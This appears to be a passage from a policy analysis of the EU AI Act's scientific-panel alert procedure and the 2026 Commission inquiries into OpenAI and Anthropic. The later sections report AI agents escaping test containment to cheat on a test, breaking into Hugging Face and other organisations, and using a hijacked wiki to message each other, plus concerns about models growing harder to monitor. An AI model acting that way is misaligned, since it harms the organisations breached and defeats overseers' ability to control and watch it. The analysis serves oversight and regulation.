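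The alert must contain the provider's point of contact, a description of the facts and the panel's reasons, and anything else the panel considers relevant. For the point of contact, Article 90 refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", although the second ground exists for models that nobody has classified yet. Presumably the AI Office will not reject an alert because the model is unclassified.

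The alert then needs a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it there.

### The AI Office's two weeks

The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to launch any of the measures in Articles 91 to 93. If it does, it first informs the AI Board, and the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures. If the AI Office decides not to launch any measures, it closes the alert.

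The two weeks run from the day the AI Office receives a "complete" alert. Until it decides, it may ask for more information, and the alert doesn't count as complete until the answer arrives. If officials sent a question on the thirteenth day, they would have another two weeks from the reply. The regulation doesn't limit how often they can do this. The deadline also applies only to the decision to start something, so a letter asking the provider for documents would meet it.

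The regulation doesn't require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert. It does require reasons when the AI Office declines to seek information from a company for the panel, or turns down a national authority that wants the panel's help. The AI Office must also report regularly to the Board on the panel's information requests, but it has to tell the Board about an alert only if it takes action. Member states might therefore never hear of an alert that it closed.

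The public might not hear of a qualified alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for business secrets and matters that touch the EU's strategic interests, but the publication rule doesn't mention alerts. An alert is arguably a kind of opinion, since warning the AI Office is one of the panel's listed tasks. The Commission could reasonably disagree.

There are good reasons to withhold an alert that describes how to misuse a model, at least until the provider has fixed the problem. These reasons don't apply to a bare statement that the panel sent an alert on a certain date and that the AI Office has closed it.

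### What an alert can lead to

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documentation and other information | The information is necessary to assess compliance or for the panel's tasks |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with access that may include source code | Information from the provider is insufficient, or the model has systemic risk |
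| Measures (Article 93) | Request compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Necessary and appropriate"; mitigation also requires an evaluation |
| Designation (Article 52) | Put the model in the systemic-risk group | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models |

The first power, requesting information, is the easiest to use. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission's request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must reply. Before sending a request, the AI Office may talk to the provider informally, which the Act calls a "structured dialogue".

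An evaluation goes much further, because *Article 92* of the AI Act provides for access to the model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, the Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing, since a company that knew which questions they had asked could fix the model's answers to only those questions.

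The Commission may appoint panel members as evaluators directly, whereas other experts normally have to answer a call or win a contract. When it checks their independence, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is stricter than the rule for joining the panel, which covers only current ties. A member whose paid testing for a provider ended six months ago could vote on an alert but might be unsuitable to carry out the resulting evaluation. The provider may also object to an evaluator it considers insufficiently independent.

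At the last stage, under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request mitigation measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article doesn't require an evaluation for withdrawal or recall, even though they are more drastic. A company facing a recall would surely argue that the Commission needs evidence at least as strong for that. Many cases may never get that far, because a company can offer commitments during the structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

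In urgent cases, the July regulation now lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. But the Commission must make an initial finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage. An alert about a dangerous model would therefore not be enough if the provider appeared to have met all its obligations.

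The panel can't compel the Commission to act on an alert. Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. Recital 163 makes follow-up sound automatic, describing alerts as something "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital cannot turn that "may" into a duty. Even if all 60 members agree, the panel can't classify a model, order a company to answer or suspend a release.

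### Asking a company for information

The panel's power to request information from a provider is separate from its power to issue alerts. The panel can request information without issuing an alert, and it can base an alert entirely on public evidence. A request needs the support of a third of the members, while an alert needs a majority.

The Commission keeps control at each stage. Even if the AI Office agrees that a request is necessary and proportionate, neither has to act. The AI Office "may" prepare a decision to send the request, and under Article 91 the Commission "may" issue it. Once the company has replied, the AI Office can still refuse to show the material to the rapporteur if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality. Any access it grants is for a limited time.

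The bigger obstacle is that only a rapporteur can make the request, and the panel doesn't appoint its own rapporteurs. The regulation assigns their appointment to the Commission in one article and to the secretariat in another, but the secretariat consists of Commission staff, so the difference hardly matters. If members start an alert on their own initiative and nobody appoints a rapporteur, they can't use the information power. A refusal would look bad, and there is no sign that the Commission intends to refuse. Still, the panel needs the Commission's cooperation to gather confidential evidence, even for a warning the Commission may not want.

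### An example: a capable model below the threshold

Suppose a company sells access to a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations. This is 40% of the threshold, so the law doesn't presume that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the company has not notified the Commission. Three panel members test the model through its public interface and discover that it is about as good as the leading models at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software that many European hospitals use.

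A case like this is plausible because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computation. Lawmakers expected this, and Article 51 lists "algorithmic improvements" as one reason for adjusting the threshold.

The three members write up their tests. They would also like to see the company's own safety tests, to find out whether it knew of the risk. If one of the three is a rapporteur, 20 members can authorise a request for them. If the AI Office takes its full two weeks and then gives the company three weeks to reply, the rapporteur and contributors would wait at least five weeks to see a document. They might sensibly go ahead without it, since their own results already give them reason to suspect a risk.

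They then put the alert to a vote. The table shows three possible results.

| In favour | Against | Not voting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 22 | Fails |
| 31 | 8 | 21 | Passes |
| 31 | 29 | 0 | Passes |

In the first case, nearly four-fifths of those who voted supported the alert, but it failed because it needed a majority of all members. A member who doesn't vote because they are on holiday or too busy to read the file has the same effect as one who votes no.

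Suppose the alert passes with 31 votes. The AI Office can ask the company for its technical documentation. Evaluating the model is harder, because Article 92 allows investigations of systemic risk only for models "with systemic risk", and nobody has yet classified this one that way.

The Commission has two ways around this. It could designate the model first and evaluate it afterwards. Or it could argue that the model belonged in the group all along, because Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, regardless of its training computation. It could then evaluate whether the company had broken its duty to notify, if the documents didn't settle the question. Designation would be safer, because the company would answer the second argument by saying that it had relied on the threshold, as most companies do.

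The Commission must consider a list of criteria to designate the model. The first three in SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the computation used for training. This model might look modest on all three. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, another criterion is the number of registered users, and a new product may not have many. But Recital 111, in Mishcon de Reya's edition, calls for an "overall assessment", so a low figure for computation doesn't rule out designation. The Commission's best argument would be the test results, because they compare the model directly with the leading ones.

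After designation, the company would take on the extra duties in Article 55, and the Commission would add the model to its public list. The company could ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons.

If the company had instead published the model for anyone to download, panel members could test it on their own computers as thoroughly as they liked, without the company's knowledge. But a recall would achieve little once thousands of people had copies. When a model stays on the company's servers, the Commission can get it switched off, but the panel sees only what the company lets customers see.

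### Where the procedure may fail

The most serious weakness is how few members can see confidential evidence. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may see material from a provider, so if an alert depended on it, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed would have to come from members who hadn't seen it. Some would trust their colleagues, but others would abstain, which counts against the alert. The rapporteur could help by writing a summary without trade secrets, though it may be impossible to explain why a safety test was inadequate without describing the test.

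Some members may also know things they can't use, because non-disclosure agreements with AI companies still bind them. The Act gives the panel no special right to override these agreements, so the member with the strongest grounds for suspicion might be unable to share them with the panel.

Voting could also be slow. The members have other jobs and live in many countries, and the panel's part of the procedure has no deadline. The rules of procedure are supposed to include a "silence procedure", which normally means that a proposal passes unless somebody objects in time. This would suit routine business, but it is less clear that the panel could use it for an alert, because silence from 31 members may not count as a decision.

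The European Commission must publish those rules, but its web page on the panel listed none when last updated on 5 November 2026. The Advisory Forum adopted its own rules eleven days later, according to Uuk. The panel would benefit from a fast track for urgent cases, with a fixed voting period of perhaps three days.

The Commission justified the majority requirement by citing an alert's "possible implications" for the provider. This concern has some merit because news of an alert could hurt a provider's share price or sales even if the AI Office later closed it. A low threshold might also produce so many alerts that officials stopped taking them seriously. But an alert has no legal effect on the provider until the Commission acts. A third of the members can ask the Commission to make a provider hand over internal documents, which is more intrusive than asking officials to consider a warning.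 A threshold of 20 members for both would have been defensible.

The Commission's discretion is the hardest problem to judge. The Commission has to deal with governments and companies that oppose strict enforcement, as the pressure over the Code showed, and closing an alert without giving reasons would be an easy way to avoid a quarrel. But an alert with automatic consequences would let 31 outside experts open an investigation into a company, and these experts are unelected and can't be held to account as the Commission can. Some of them may have worked for the company's competitors. It is reasonable for the Commission, as the public authority, to take the final decision.

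A duty to give reasons would keep that division of responsibility. The AI Office could adopt one now by promising to explain to the panel why it was closing an alert and to inform the Board. If panel members thought the reasons were poor, they could send a new alert with better evidence, since no rule limits them to one.

Companies also have a complaint, because a provider facing a fine might never see the alert that started the case. Under the July regulation, its right to see the Commission's file doesn't cover the panel's internal documents. The Commission must still give it the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, apart from confidential passages, and at least 21 days to respond. That is adequate protection if the Commission proves its case with its own evidence, but less so if it relies heavily on the experts' judgement.

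### No known alert by December 2026

There was no public record of a qualified alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's report on the panel's November meeting covers the AI Office's first enforcement actions and the panel's plans, but doesn't mention an alert. The panel could have issued one confidentially, because the Commission doesn't have to announce alerts.

The panel is unlikely to have issued an alert, because it was only six months old and still deciding what to work on. It also didn't need an alert to get involved after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious incidents that summer, since the AI Office let the panel contribute questions to the Office's requests for information.

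## The panel's part in the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025 the Commission expected to rely on qualified alerts from the scientific panel to monitor models in the year before the Commission gained its investigative powers (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). But the panel had no members for the first ten months of that year, and its first real task was to give advice. In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, members suggested questions for the AI Office to ask OpenAI and Anthropic.

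### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It reported the intrusion to the police, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not know whose model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their closed test environment and caused the breach (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the models did this to cheat on the test they were taking. Days later Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

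In another case, in Germany, OpenAI's agents took over a disused wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

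The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that almost everything known about that breach came from OpenAI. The Commission therefore had good reason to start by asking for documents.

### From the first questions to the reported investigations

| Step in 2026 | Date | The panel's known part |
|---|---|---|
| First formal information requests | Late August | None |
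| Special meeting with Executive Vice-President Virkkunen | 9 October | Discussed the incidents and warned of wider trends |
| Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | After 9 October | Contributed questions |
| Regular meeting of the panel | 23 November | Heard about enforcement and planned its own work |
| Assessment of the companies' replies | Under way in early December | Not public |
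| Formal investigations | Reported for December or January | Not public |

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. She did not name the companies. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying.

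The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July, so the AI Office could have consulted it on these questions, but there is no public sign that it did. The special meeting came eleven weeks after OpenAI's admission. Its agenda included the incidents and "monitorability", meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the members in her opening remarks that the August questions had covered whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

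The experts had concerns beyond the individual incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. They worried that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. They were also concerned that more capable models tended to drift further from what their designers intended.

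Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests on 14 October. It reported that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

After the special meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. The European Commission says the requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. According to the news outlet Rapporteur, cited by Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

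At the meeting on 23 November, the AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and the priorities on which it needed scientific advice. The members, who had already helped with a live case, spent the afternoon planning their first projects, on evaluations, socio-technical risks and the Code's four mandatory risks.

### Why an alert would have added little

The companies had disclosed the incidents themselves, and the AI Office was already using its power to demand information. The panel would have needed 31 votes to issue an alert about something officials already knew.

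Advising also suited the panel's expertise better. Someone who has run safety tests knows which records a laboratory should have kept and can ask for those specifically, while a broad question about security tends to get an answer with little detail.

The disadvantage of such advice is that the AI Office has no deadline for dealing with it. The Office could have dropped a question without telling anyone outside the panel. Members who thought it had dropped an important one could still propose an alert, so this formal power may be useful even if they never use it.

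### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters also concluded that the breach probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules.

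"We won't enforce in the testing phase," an anonymous Commission official told Euronews. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Euronews reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison makes sense as policy but has little support in the Act's text. The definition of systemic risk includes an impact on the EU market, but the exemption depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, and an escape does not count as a release. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which does not describe an accident well.

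The Commission would do better to start from products already on sale. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the European DIGITAL SME Alliance describes as a released product available in Europe. If OpenAI had already released it there by the time of the test, the exemption would not cover the test of that model, though it might still cover the other model involved.

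Article 55 also helps the Commission, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models, as well as from their release and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies could reply that the exemption in Article 2 limits everything that follows it, including Article 55. No court has ruled on the question.

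A further difficulty is that both companies disclosed their breaches before enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Both had also signed the Code, so the Commission's promise to assume good faith covered them until that date. This may be one reason the Commission asked what they had changed since, as it can judge their later conduct without using its powers retroactively.

The dispute affects how far the panel can see into a company, because it depends on the AI Office to obtain confidential information.

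| Reading of the Act | What the AI Office could demand |
|---|---|
| Testing before release is always exempt | Information about released models |
| The exemption ends when a model escapes and affects the EU | The same, plus information about the escape |
| Providers must also manage risks from development | The same, plus how they contain unreleased models |

Panel members can give their opinion of an unreleased model under any of these readings. But under the narrowest one, the AI Office could not make the company produce the evidence and could close an alert about the model by saying that the Act did not apply. The Commission official's reading would let the panel investigate an escape only after it had happened. Only the broadest reading would let the panel help check a company's containment beforehand, when its advice would be most useful.

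### How much the AI Office needs outside help

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan. Agence Europe reported in June that the safety unit had more than 40, which may refer to a different team or reflect a different way of counting, but the group is small by either figure. If the Code's chairs were right to expect 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models, 36 staff would mean about two to seven for each provider.

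These officials may have to question several companies at once, read the replies and prepare evaluations while new models keep appearing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in early October that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The panel has more members than the unit has staff, but its members have other jobs and can't replace full-time investigators.

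The Commission has other sources of help. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired outside specialists to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. They included METR, which tests advanced models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to its Mythos model, also supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office.

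Panel members can raise subjects the Commission has overlooked, whereas a contractor answers the questions the Commission pays it to answer. The panel's independence from the AI Office is therefore important, and one appointment has made that independence less clear. On 31 July the Commission announced that Alessandro Abate, a panel member, was joining the AI Office as its Lead Scientific Adviser (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). The Commission's list of panel members still included him on 5 November.

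The ban on ties to providers doesn't cover working for the regulator, and an adviser who knows both bodies could help them work together. But Abate would be in an awkward position if the panel voted on an alert that his colleagues at the AI Office didn't want. The Commission could avoid this by having him give up his vote or by replacing him with someone from its reserve list.

### What is known about the panel's influence

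Only the broad subjects of the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are public. The Commission has not published their wording, how many came from the panel, which members wrote them or whether the AI Office rejected any.

Some subjects of the inquiries match what the panel had discussed. Its members had feared that many incidents were going unreported, and the AI Office asked about all breaches of containment. Monitorability was on the panel's agenda on 9 October, and the Commission later asked about it. But officials may have put these subjects on the agenda because they already planned to ask about them, so the panel may have influenced the choice of subjects or mostly improved the wording of the questions.

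It is also unclear whether any members have seen the replies. Those who framed the questions would be well placed to notice an evasive answer. But the replies probably contain trade secrets and security details, and the procedure that lets a rapporteur see information requested by the panel may not apply, because the AI Office made these requests itself.

The preamble to the panel's regulation, published on EUR-Lex, calls for the panel to carry out its tasks "in a transparent manner". The AI Office has good reasons to keep the companies' answers confidential while it considers investigating them. It has much weaker reasons to withhold the questions, which the companies have already seen. Publishing the questions, with sensitive details removed, would show outsiders what the panel had added.

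### The investigations reported for the winter

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg only that it was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". Stanciuc reported no decision on 6 December.

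In an open letter in November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and other campaigners urged EU leaders to follow up the Commission's information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies say about their own tests. The panel's vice-chair has led The Future Society, a connection that a company facing a fine might raise.

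If the Commission decides to examine the models themselves, it could appoint panel members as evaluators under its July regulation, which has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.
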